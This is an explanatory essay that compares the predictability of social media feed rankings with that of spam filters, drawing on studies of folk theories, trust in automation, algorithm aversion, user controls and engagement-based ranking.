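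Participants failed to predict the pronoun count's rankings, even though a programmer could write that deterministic rule in a line or two, because hardly anyone looking at a political feed thinks of counting pronouns. They did predict the rankings based on GPT-4o's ratings, which come from a large neural network that nobody can follow step by step, because their own sense of good writing usually led them to the same post.

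Both rankings by writing quality used GPT-4o's ratings, so the model was equally opaque in each. People's accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing when the researchers reversed the order for some posts, because "good writing first" no longer described the feed.

### Right answers from wrong theories

Finding the right concept was much harder than using it. After the test, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked. Those whose description matched it completely had predicted correctly 97.5 percent of the time. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a complete or close match, and 125 of those 133 had seen one of the five rankings that met every condition. Many others who saw those five rankings predicted well with a theory that was at least partly wrong.

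They could do this because features of posts tend to go together. In the pairs that tested the ranking by likes, the post with more likes always had more replies, retweets and views too, so a participant who believed that retweets decided the order could predict it just as well. One participant always put the shorter post first and was right 87 percent of the time, although the algorithm used the formula with likes, retweets and views. Two others predicted the pronoun ranking almost perfectly by placing posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower.

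These coincidences make the result for writing quality less clear. In 85 percent of those pairs, the better-written post was also the less toxic one, and participants gave an exact description of this algorithm less often than of the others that met all three conditions. Some participants may have been spotting insults instead of judging the writing. Either way, they used a familiar idea to predict the output of a large language model, which is the theory's main claim.

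An earlier version of the experiment had a more serious problem, because people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although the researchers considered that ranking not compact. Popowski and colleagues found that participants had used other theories that happened to fit. When the researchers ran a follow-up with posts for which those theories did not work, accuracy fell. They then dropped this ranking and two others, added many more, and ran the version with 25 rankings.

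The researchers reported all of this, and the follow-up supports their explanation. But the clearer result comes from a design they revised after an earlier version gave less clear results. Nine of the 25 rankings were also in that earlier version, so the researchers already had evidence of how predictable those were.

The test was easier than real life in several ways. One post in each pair came from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth, whereas someone using a real feed may wonder why a photo came fourth rather than third. All the posts were political, which probably made differences in tone stand out. The algorithms never changed, and they ranked posts the same way for everyone.

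In other ways the task was harder than predicting a real feed. Participants had about 20 minutes, while users have months to watch a feed and can compare notes with friends. Some of the rankings were ones no platform would use, such as one that favoured posts with many odd digits in their engagement counts. The researchers also treated each condition as either met or not met, though they say the conditions are matters of degree.

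### Why engagement formulas are hard to predict

The experiment included few rankings that a platform might really use. Popowski and colleagues expect people to do badly at predicting most such rankings, although engagement comes to mind very easily. Among participants whose ranking had nothing to do with engagement, 44 percent believed that engagement played a part.

Ranking is hard to predict partly because a user's idea of engagement may not match the one the feed uses. Two people who both know that a feed ranks by engagement can disagree about which post will come first. With the sunrise photo and the coach's post, the order depended on how much more a reply counts than a like. A user who does not know the weights has to rely on a rough idea of them, and the numbers under each post do not show the predictions that X's formula uses.

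Users also can't see some of the signals. Popowski and colleagues give the example of viewing time, since nothing on a post shows how long people looked at it. If X gives more weight to reading time, as Musk's plans from October 2026 suggest it might, users could find its feed harder to predict even if the new models are better at predicting their behavior.

A compact description no longer fits a feed once the platform adds goals besides engagement. The researchers imagine a feed that combines engagement with political balance, time limits on database servers and the expected benefit to advertisers. X's real feed penalizes authors who post a lot, boosts people who follow each other and has a rule for the Brazilian elections. It is hard to think of one idea that would cover all of these.

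The researchers are less clear about whether engagement on its own is compact. When they define compactness, they say many people can treat a large set of signals as one thing called engagement. Later they list compactness among the problems, because people do not know which combination of signals a platform uses. The two conditions overlap here, since someone with only a vague idea of engagement will also apply it differently from the software.

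Personalisation could make prediction easier. Almost everyone comes up with the simple idea that "it picks what I like". Popowski and colleagues think this may match what feeds do fairly well, but they did not test it. Knowing that an automated TikTok account liked gaming was enough to guess the topic of most of the videos it was shown, but not to predict which of two gaming videos the feed would pick.

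### What users believe about their feeds

People have to know that an algorithm exists before they can form a theory of it. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom did not know that software chose which posts they saw. When the researchers asked whether a public post by an imaginary friend called Sarah would appear in their feed, the unaware users said it would. When they missed a real friend's post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely, or that the friend had chosen to leave them out.

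Of the 15 who knew about the algorithm, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared in their feed much more often than others. They could infer from this that something was filtering the posts, but not which posts it would remove. The share of people who are unaware of feed algorithms is probably much lower now.

People who know that an algorithm exists have very different ideas of how it works. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, a later study, identified ten folk theories through interviews with 40 Facebook users. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* compares such theories with beliefs about home thermostats. Some people think a thermostat is a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Others think it works like a valve, so they turn it up further to warm the room faster. The valve theory is wrong for most heating systems, but people who hold it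 still heat their homes.

*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case on Instagram. A student who had recently moved from India to the United States wanted friends at home to see photos of life there. After running a search, the student decided that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post, and began to use them differently. The photos then got more attention from the intended audience. The researchers call this theory "good enough", whether or not it is correct. It helped with one task, but the student might still have been unable to predict which of two photos with the same hashtags would reach more people.

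That student was one of 28 people, aged 19 to 25, whom DeVito and colleagues interviewed about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. They asked each person to arrange cards showing what they thought determined who saw their posts, then offered more cards with factors from earlier research. About 61 percent had theories that the researchers judged open to change. One, who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of how Facebook's feed works, tripled the number of factors after seeing the new cards. About 29 percent held firmly to their theories, which they had based mostly on their own observations of the platform.

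When participants asked whether their ideas were right, the interviewers said they did not know. Research on folk theories usually records what people believe without checking it against the real algorithm. The ranking experiment did part of this checking. In that experiment, participants whose theory was completely wrong predicted correctly 55 percent of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

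It also suggests why people keep poor theories. More than 50 participants said they had added features to a simple theory when a practice pair contradicted it, but participants with several features in mind rarely said how those features combined. One participant thought the order had something to do with views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Almost any feed would fit that description, so no single pair of posts could refute it, and it gave no way to choose between the two posts.

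A wrong theory can harm someone who posts. DeVito (2021) describes a user who had to rely on her folk theory to decide who was likely to see her posts, with risks ranging from embarrassment to harassment and physical threats.

People who only read or watch also have to guess how their actions will change their feeds. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, note that users who press "not interested" on a video cannot tell whether the system has inferred the wider preference behind it. Some rewatch videos to show that they want more of the same. In *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), participants believed that feed algorithms treat all posts alike, whatever their emotional content. Popowski and colleagues recommend testing how well people predict the effect of an action on a feed separately from how well they predict which of two posts will rank higher.

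### Showing people the formula

Publishing the weights should help if unknown weights are part of the problem, but an experiment on apartment prices suggests that a visible formula helps people only if it is short. Popowski and colleagues suggest that platforms explain more precisely how they weight different actions, and X's August 2026 release gives exact figures.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed people apartments in New York and asked them to guess the price a model would predict for each. The model was a weighted sum, like the formula that scores posts in a feed. For example, each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price.

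Some participants saw a version of the model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others saw one with six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and the rest saw only its predictions. For the ten ordinary apartments in the test, both versions predicted the same price after rounding, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

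People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worst, behind both groups who saw no weights. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices one-tenth as high. They had not planned the comparison that put the eight-feature group with visible weights last, but finding the same result twice makes chance an unlikely explanation.

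The eight-feature formula was deterministic and fully disclosed, so anyone with a calculator could have worked out its prediction. But participants had to judge by eye, and eight terms were apparently too many to combine that way. This fits the idea that compactness matters, though guessing a price is a different task from choosing between two posts. X's formula has about sixty terms, so most people may get more use from a short summary of the published weights, such as "replies count far more than likes", than from trying to apply the formula.

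Seeing the weights also did not help people notice the model's mistakes. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected the price less than those who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants in a note, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People who predict a system well can therefore still miss its mistakes.

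### Applying the conditions to spam

None of these experiments tested whether people can predict a spam filter, so applying the theory to email is an untested inference. Still, the concept of "unwanted bulk mail" appears to meet all three conditions. It is available to anyone with an email account, and the folder is labeled "spam", a hint that participants in the ranking experiment did not get. It is compact, because one word covers pill advertisements, fake lotteries and requests for help transferring a fortune. It also seems to be aligned for most messages, because the filter puts them where the recipient would have put them.

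A Gmail user can therefore correctly predict that a stranger's offer of cheap pills will go to the spam folder, without knowing that a neural network will classify it. The participants who predicted GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality were in a similar position. If the theory holds for email, it would explain why spam filters seem predictable even though many no longer rely mainly on fixed rules. People who attribute that predictability to rules may be mistaken.

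SpamAssassin's hand-written rules support this reading. The rule that looks for digits in the sender's address is explicit, but a recipient is about as unlikely to think of it as someone reading political posts is to think of counting pronouns. To the extent that people can predict SpamAssassin's decisions, they can probably do so because its rules together roughly match the familiar idea of spam. A feed could be predictable for the same reason. Popowski and colleagues point out that people could predict a very complex algorithm if it put posts about food at the top.

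Spam filters may also seem more predictable than they are. Most people rarely open their spam folder, so they miss many of the cases they would have predicted wrongly. Everyday email includes many easy cases, such as a note from a colleague or an obvious scam, and predicting these is like predicting the order of two posts from opposite ends of a ranking.

Newsletters are harder to predict. A shop's newsletter is certainly bulk mail, but whether it is unwanted depends on the reader. One person signed up for a discount and forgot, while another reads every issue. Whether Gmail marks it as spam can also depend on how many other recipients have complained and whether the sender has set up authentication correctly. Few recipients would think of either factor, and they can't see the complaints. Similarly, the freelancer's word-counting filter diverted the running club's email, which any member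 would expect to find in the inbox.

The idea of spam probably helps least in predicting how filters treat political email. In the untouched accounts of the 2020 audit by Iqbal and colleagues, Outlook sent most campaign messages to the spam folder, while Gmail sent most Republican emails but few Democratic ones there. Someone who considered all campaign email unwanted bulk mail, and so predicted that all of it would go to spam, would have been right about most messages at Outlook and most Republican emails at Gmail, but wrong about most Democratic emails at Gmail. Someone who considered all campaign email wanted would have had the opposite results. Neither person would have predicted from their view of spam that the two services would treat the parties so differently.

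Researchers could test the inference with the ranking experiment's method, by showing people pairs of emails, one that a filter had delivered and one that it had sent to spam, and asking which was which. If the inference is right, people should do very well with obvious scams and personal messages, but not much better than guessing when both emails are newsletters or campaign appeals.

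## How predictability and control affect trust

People who can't predict their feeds still open them every day. Daily use doesn't necessarily mean trust, because people also depend on things they don't trust, such as a bus that is often late. Popowski and colleagues cite earlier research in calling predictability integral to trust, but they designed their ranking experiment to test prediction, not whether a more predictable feed would earn more trust. The answer to that question depends partly on what trust is.

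### Reliance and trust

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, explains the difference with a teacher who notices that someone walks past the door every day at 11:55 a.m. and starts using this as a signal to leave for class. If the person doesn't appear one day, the teacher is disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the person had promised to knock and then didn't, the teacher would feel betrayed. Baier took the possibility of betrayal as a sign of trust, and thought that people could rely on objects but not trust them.

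The passer-by is very predictable, yet the teacher only relies on them. On Baier's account, predictability can support reliance without producing trust.

Baier thought trusting someone means crediting them with goodwill. Onora O'Neill objected that patients may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Most later philosophers have dropped the goodwill requirement but kept the idea that people can trust only someone who has intentions or commitments. If they are right, a Gmail user who trusts the spam filter is really trusting Google, and someone who is wary of X's feed is really wary of the company.

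Nguyen accepts that this is one form of trust but describes another, an unquestioning attitude, which people can have towards objects. Someone crossing firm ground doesn't wonder whether it will hold, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes they test each step. They still rely on the muddy ground, because they put their weight on it, but they don't trust it. Trust in this sense is a general tendency not to question something, so it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional check.

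A person who hasn't opened their spam folder for months trusts the filter in Nguyen's sense. If they then find a job offer in the folder, they may start checking it every morning. They still rely on the filter but no longer trust it, although it works as it did before.

Nguyen includes the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Twitter among the things people trust. The Facebook users who did not know that an algorithm chose their posts are an extreme case, since they could not have questioned it. Learning about the algorithm could have ended that kind of trust without making the feed any less predictable.

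### From predictability to faith

Psychologists have given predictability a larger role. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) argued that the basis of trust in close relationships changes as the relationship develops. At first, people trust a partner because they can anticipate what the partner will do. Later, they see the partner as dependable, a judgement about character as well as particular actions. Eventually they have faith, a general confidence that they can rely on the partner.

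Muir and other researchers extended the study of trust to machines. Lee and See (2004) reviewed this work in *Trust in automation*. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. They also matched the three stages of trust to three kinds of information: how well the machine performs, how it works, and why its designers built it.

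A Gmail user has several reasons to trust the spam filter. It has kept the inbox mostly free of junk for years, its purpose seems obvious, and the user may know that it learns from people's reports. The user of an engagement-ranked feed also sees how it performs every day, but may doubt that the platform built it to serve them. According to Lee and See, trust based on understanding an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. They also warn that demonstrating reliability may not win trust if people's concerns about values go unanswered. Users could therefore find a feed easier to predict and still distrust its purpose.

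Lee and See want people's trust in a machine to match what it can do, rather than to be as high as possible. They call this match calibration. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Someone who never opens their spam folder trusts the filter too much if it often diverts mail they want, while someone who searches the folder every morning trusts it too little if it makes one mistake a year.

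Trust can also be specific to one function. Someone may trust Gmail to catch scams but not to sort newsletters, and so check the spam folder only when a newsletter fails to arrive. A trusting attitude also does not always make people careless. In one study that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a measure of complacency about automation noticed 53.4 percent of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7 percent for those who scored low.

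Predictability alone does not justify trust. A filter that sends every message from the user's bank to the spam folder is predictable, but the user would be right not to trust it. The same goes for a feed that reliably shows gambling clips to someone trying to quit gambling.

People also trust experts whose decisions they can't predict. Patients expect a competent diagnosis from their doctor without knowing what it will be, and if they could predict it, they would hardly need the doctor. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the profession, without knowing how able a particular engineer is.

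People's trust in filters and feeds depends more on this second kind of prediction. A Gmail user can't list tomorrow's emails but expects to find most of the wanted ones in the inbox. The running club member may correctly expect tomorrow's feed to be full of running and still doubt that half an hour on it will be worthwhile.

### Explaining a disappointing result

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested whether explaining an algorithm helps people trust it. In an online course, 103 learners graded one another's essays, and software adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned the learners to three groups. One group saw only the final grade, with a sentence saying it came from their peers. Another also read a short explanation of how and why the software adjusted grades. The third group received that explanation along with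 the original grades and the adjustments.

The learners had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the learner's own. All the learners then answered questions about how well they understood the grading, whether it was fair and accurate, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

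| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when it was lower than expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Final grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Final grade, explanation and original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Among learners who saw only the final grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others did. The explanation removed this gap, but the gap returned when learners also saw the original grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures may have confused learners, who rated their understanding lower than those who saw only the explanation. The figures may also have drawn attention back to the disappointing grade.

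The explanation that helped did not make the system much easier to predict. It referred to "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have used to work out a grade. But learners also read that the software corrected for unfair graders, and Kizilcec thinks this assurance may have been necessary. If so, the explanation restored trust by giving learners a reason to think the procedure was fair.

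The experiment offers some evidence that surprises reduce trust. However, too few learners received a better grade than they expected for Kizilcec to study pleasant surprises, so the low trust scores may reflect disappointment rather than surprise. The sample was also small, averaging about 17 learners per figure in the table.

People seem to want explanations of feeds in similar circumstances. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people who used Facebook for at least two hours a day. The participants mostly wanted an explanation when they saw unfamiliar content, and they wanted it to be short and free of technical terms. They thought explanations would improve their experience, but most had never received one, so they were guessing how they would react.

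The experiment on apartment prices tested the link more directly. People who saw the weights of a two-feature model could predict its prices best. But Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* that participants were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple, visible model than a complex, hidden one. Following advice is a measure of reliance, not trust, but if being able to predict a model greatly increased people's trust in it, their reliance on it would probably increase too.

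### Mistakes that people see

Seeing an algorithm make mistakes can make people rely on it less, even when it is better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies. In the first, 361 people used information from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Before the predictions that counted, some participants practised on 15 students, some saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 students, some did both and some did neither. Those who practised or saw the model's predictions also learned the correct answers. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

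The model was the better choice, since in the group that saw both sets of practice predictions, it was off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants were off by 27. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Practising affected people's confidence in themselves less. That averaged 2.70 among those who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

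The researchers found the same pattern when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The pattern also appeared when people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's.

Most participants who had not seen the model's results chose to use it, so these findings do not mean that people distrust algorithms from the start. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included forecasting how popular songs would be and whether people would find each other attractive. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as most participants in the MBA study did.

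If visible mistakes reduce trust, spam filters have an advantage over feeds. When a filter diverts a wanted email, the email goes into a folder that most people rarely open. Spam that reaches the inbox is easier to notice, but a good filter lets little of it through. A feed also hides some of its mistakes, because users don't see the good posts it left out, but the dull posts it ranks too highly appear at the top of the screen. The club member may scroll past twenty of these in a morning and could notice each one as a mistake.

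This comparison goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments used forecasts with a correct answer and money at stake, while a post about stretching has no correct place in a feed. Still, the argument suggests that people might lose trust in a feed because they see more of its errors than of a spam filter's, even if the filter were just as hard to predict.

### A small amount of control

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted students' results in a maths test. They learned that they could use a model whose predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, only 32 percent used it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent used it.

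The researchers then tested how much control people needed, with 816 participants recruited online. This time 47 percent used the model when they couldn't change its predictions. When they could adjust them, 71 percent used it if the limit was 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent if it was 2. Two percentiles is small compared with the model's average error of 17.5. People seem to have wanted some control, but not necessarily enough to correct the model's mistakes.

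Bohlen and colleagues tested the same idea with a different task and added an explanation of the model. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with the help of a model that was off by 80 bicycles on average. Some could adjust the model's predictions, and some saw graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected those predictions. Participants were again significantly more likely to use the model when they could adjust its predictions. The graphs had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Only 180 of the participants had to choose whether to use the model, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of the graphs.

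In these experiments, people who could adjust the model relied on it more, and they made better predictions because using it was a good decision. The same effect could mislead users of a feed, since a platform could gain their confidence with a control that changes almost nothing. In Lee and See's terms, users' trust would rise while the system's capabilities stayed the same.

### The spam folder as recourse

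The spam folder lets email users find and correct a filter's mistakes. A member who misses the running club's email can find it in the folder and move it to the inbox. The correction takes effect immediately, regardless of how the filter works. It may also change the filter's later decisions, as it did at Gmail in the 2020 audit of political email.

This recourse doesn't cover mail that the server refused, and only the recipient can use it, so the secretary who sent the email can't move it to anyone's inbox. It also helps only people who check the spam folder, and those who trust the filter most, in Nguyen's sense, are the least likely to do so. But even they can search it when an expected message doesn't arrive.

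A feed doesn't show what it left out. The club member can look for missed posts on the coach's profile, but has to remember the coach first. Switching to a reverse-chronological feed reveals more if the member has time to read everything. Even a complete list of the strangers' posts that the software passed over would be useless, because nobody could search through millions of them.

Designers could change much of the difference in recourse between spam filters and ranked feeds without changing how either system makes decisions. An email provider could delete suspected spam without telling anyone, and the filter would be just as accurate, but users couldn't recover legitimate messages it caught. A platform could keep a folder of posts from followed accounts that it ranked too low to show. The difference in recourse is large at present, but it comes from what designers chose to display and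 from the number of items involved.

### Whether feed controls work

Instead of a spam folder, most feeds offer buttons such as "Show less" and "Not interested". These usually give the algorithm another signal, so the user has to wait to see whether later posts change. Barua and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that negative feedback on YouTube has limited impact. They also note that people rarely use such controls, partly because it is hard to tell whether they have worked.

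TikTok users have reported that pressing "Not Interested" doesn't stop the app from recommending similar content, including content that may harm them. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a method for testing TikTok's controls with automated accounts. The researchers can copy an account after an initial run and compare the effects of different controls on copies that share a history. This is useful because separate accounts can see very different videos even when they behave identically, as Mosnar and colleagues found. The researchers also caution that an audit may detect a change that is still much smaller than users expected.

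Audits of controls have the same weaknesses as other audits of feeds. Mosnar and colleagues note that automated accounts often behave unrealistically and lack the variety of real users. They also had difficulty reproducing earlier TikTok results, which suggests that findings about a button may not last long either. In 2025 they reported that auditors had concentrated on search engines and YouTube, and had not yet examined Instagram or YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts.

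For a study published in 2026, Barua and colleagues built Compass, a browser extension for controlling YouTube Shorts. Users describe what they want to see more of or avoid, and Compass compares each upcoming video with these descriptions, with help from a language model. It removes videos that match something the user wants to avoid. If fewer than 6 percent of the videos over 48 hours match something the user wants more of, Compass searches for suitable videos and watches and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm responds as if the user had done so. If this isn't enough, it inserts videos directly into the feed.

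Compass also prompts users for feedback as they scroll, for instance on whether a video about human culture counts as one of the "scientific fun facts" they requested. It sometimes suggests a new preference after a user dislikes a video.

Fifteen people took part in a ten-day trial, with up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a version with the same page for entering preferences, but without the questions and suggestions. This version deleted unwanted videos and tried to steer YouTube's algorithm once, when they created a preference. After that, they had to press a button to make it try again.

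| | Compass | Simpler version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of videos matching what users wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times each user refined a preference, on average | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Average rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw, as expected, since both versions deleted it. Compass's advantage came from finding more of what people wanted. It steered YouTube's algorithm about 21 times per user, compared with 6 times for the simpler version, whose users pressed the button less than twice on average. People therefore felt more in control when the software did more for them, though it acted on preferences they had stated and showed them what it was doing.

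The trial was small, and the researchers recruited participants through personal connections, mainly seeking people aged 18 to 24. They measured perceived control, which may not translate into trust. Compass also had to imitate a user's behaviour and alter the page, so the results are evidence of what controls could achieve, not of how well YouTube's own buttons work.

One user of the simpler version forgot it existed. Another couldn't tell whether their written preferences were too vague or the system wasn't responding to them. Someone who moves an email out of the spam folder doesn't have this doubt, because the message appears in the inbox straight away.

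## What each system is built to achieve

A spam filter predicts a judgement that users state themselves ("this is spam"), while a feed predicts what users will do, and people often do things they later regret. Google learns that a Gmail user wanted an email when they move it out of the spam folder. But when the running club member writes an angry reply to the coach's post, X learns only that they replied, not whether they want more posts like it or wish they had never seen it.

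### What a click means

Engineers can't record whether a post was worth someone's time, so they record proxies that they expect to correlate with it, such as likes, comments and viewing time. According to a paper on feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute, these proxies also measure the attention that platforms sell to advertisers, so feeds benefit advertisers first and users second.

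In an interview in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote *How Platform Recommenders Work*, called a click an ambiguous signal because it doesn't show what the person thought of the article after reading it.

A spam report is also a click, but it shows that the user doesn't want the message. This is true even when people misuse the button to get rid of a newsletter they signed up for. In the 2020 audit of political email, Gmail's filter responded strongly when the researchers moved messages between folders, but hardly at all when they opened them. This is sensible, since a filter that treated opening an email as approval would learn to deliver the scams with the most tempting subject lines.

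Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, puts the complaint about feeds in terms of Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. Someone trying to quit gambling may want to watch a gambling clip (a first-order desire) and want not to want it (a second-order desire). Brown argues that feeds frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires. But Brown thinks a surprising recommendation can prompt people to question who they are, so a feed that showed users only what they had already endorsed would have drawbacks too.

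### One more post

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people who act against their own preferences. It introduces the model with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, which the host then refills. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping that someone would take them away. The model assumes that the platform, like the host, only wants to please. Any harm in the model therefore comes from treating what people do as what they want, not from greed.

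The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Suppose each post is worth 2 points to the club member, who could get 1 point from spending the same time on something else. After each post, there is a 90 percent chance that the reflective self is still interested. That interest lasts ten posts on average, so the member leaves with 10 more points than the other activity would have given.

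The impulsive self can delay the exit. Each post has some chance, *p*, of being so tempting that the member goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Once the reflective self has lost interest, every further post is worth nothing and still costs the 1 point that the member could have had elsewhere. With these numbers, the formulas are:

posts viewed = 10 + p ÷ (1 − p)

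net benefit = 10 − p ÷ (1 − p)

| Chance that a post triggers the impulse | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the member worse off, so the reflective self decides not to open the app. If a platform made its posts steadily more tempting, sessions would get longer and longer until the member suddenly quit.

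The platform can't detect the problem from session length alone. Suppose it had instead improved its posts so that the member's real interest lasted for 14 posts, with no impulsive viewing. The member would still view 14 posts but would gain 14 points, compared with 6 in the table.

In the model, engagement and the member's benefit can rise together for a while if more tempting posts are also more valuable. Suppose the value of a post rises from 2 points towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. The member's benefit then peaks at about 14.7 points when *p* is 68 percent, and up to that point a platform that raises engagement also helps the member. The benefit falls to zero when *p* is about 95 percent, where the average session is longest, at 29.5 posts.

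The model shows how a well-meaning platform could go wrong, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that the reflective self is always right, which is debatable. Someone who resolves to read only serious news and then enjoys a dog video hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### What users say about their posts

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined whether Twitter's engagement-ranked feed departed from what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they studied 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed participants these tweets in random order and asked, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

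Participants liked tweets from the engagement-ranked feed slightly more overall than tweets from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). But they liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets from the two feeds, the figure would be about 45 times in 100.

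Readers also judged political tweets in the ranked feed to express more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations, and felt angrier themselves. Tweets that the ranking chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. The ranked feed made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring users back.

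The researchers then built a third feed by taking each person's roughly twenty tweets and keeping the ten that the person most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while keeping attacks on opponents. People who get what they say they want may therefore see less disagreement. A platform with millions of posts might find civil posts by opponents that users would welcome, but the twenty tweets included few of those.

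The study covered the feeds at only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the baseline, since people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X's feed with the broader values of 715 users. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the researchers surveyed each person on 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in the person's feeds on the same scale. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the person's values than posts that fitted them. This is a less direct test than asking about each post, because someone may want to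 read about things they disapprove of, as people often do when they follow the news.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feed should promote, and software re-ranked the posts to match. The new order did not correlate with the engagement-ranked order. If engagement were a good proxy for these values, the two orders should have been similar.

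### Experiments on people's own feeds

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to reverse-chronological feeds (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Over three months, these users spent an average of 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. They saw more political content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

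A later experiment on X suggests a reason for that null result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of these users, 4,965 completed the study. Because 24 percent had already been using the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

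| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | Rose by 0.14 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Views on policy and current events | More conservative by 0.12 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |
| Wellbeing | No significant change | No significant change |

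People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so an algorithm's earlier choices could still shape a chronological feed. This could explain why switching off Meta's algorithms seemed to change nothing. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

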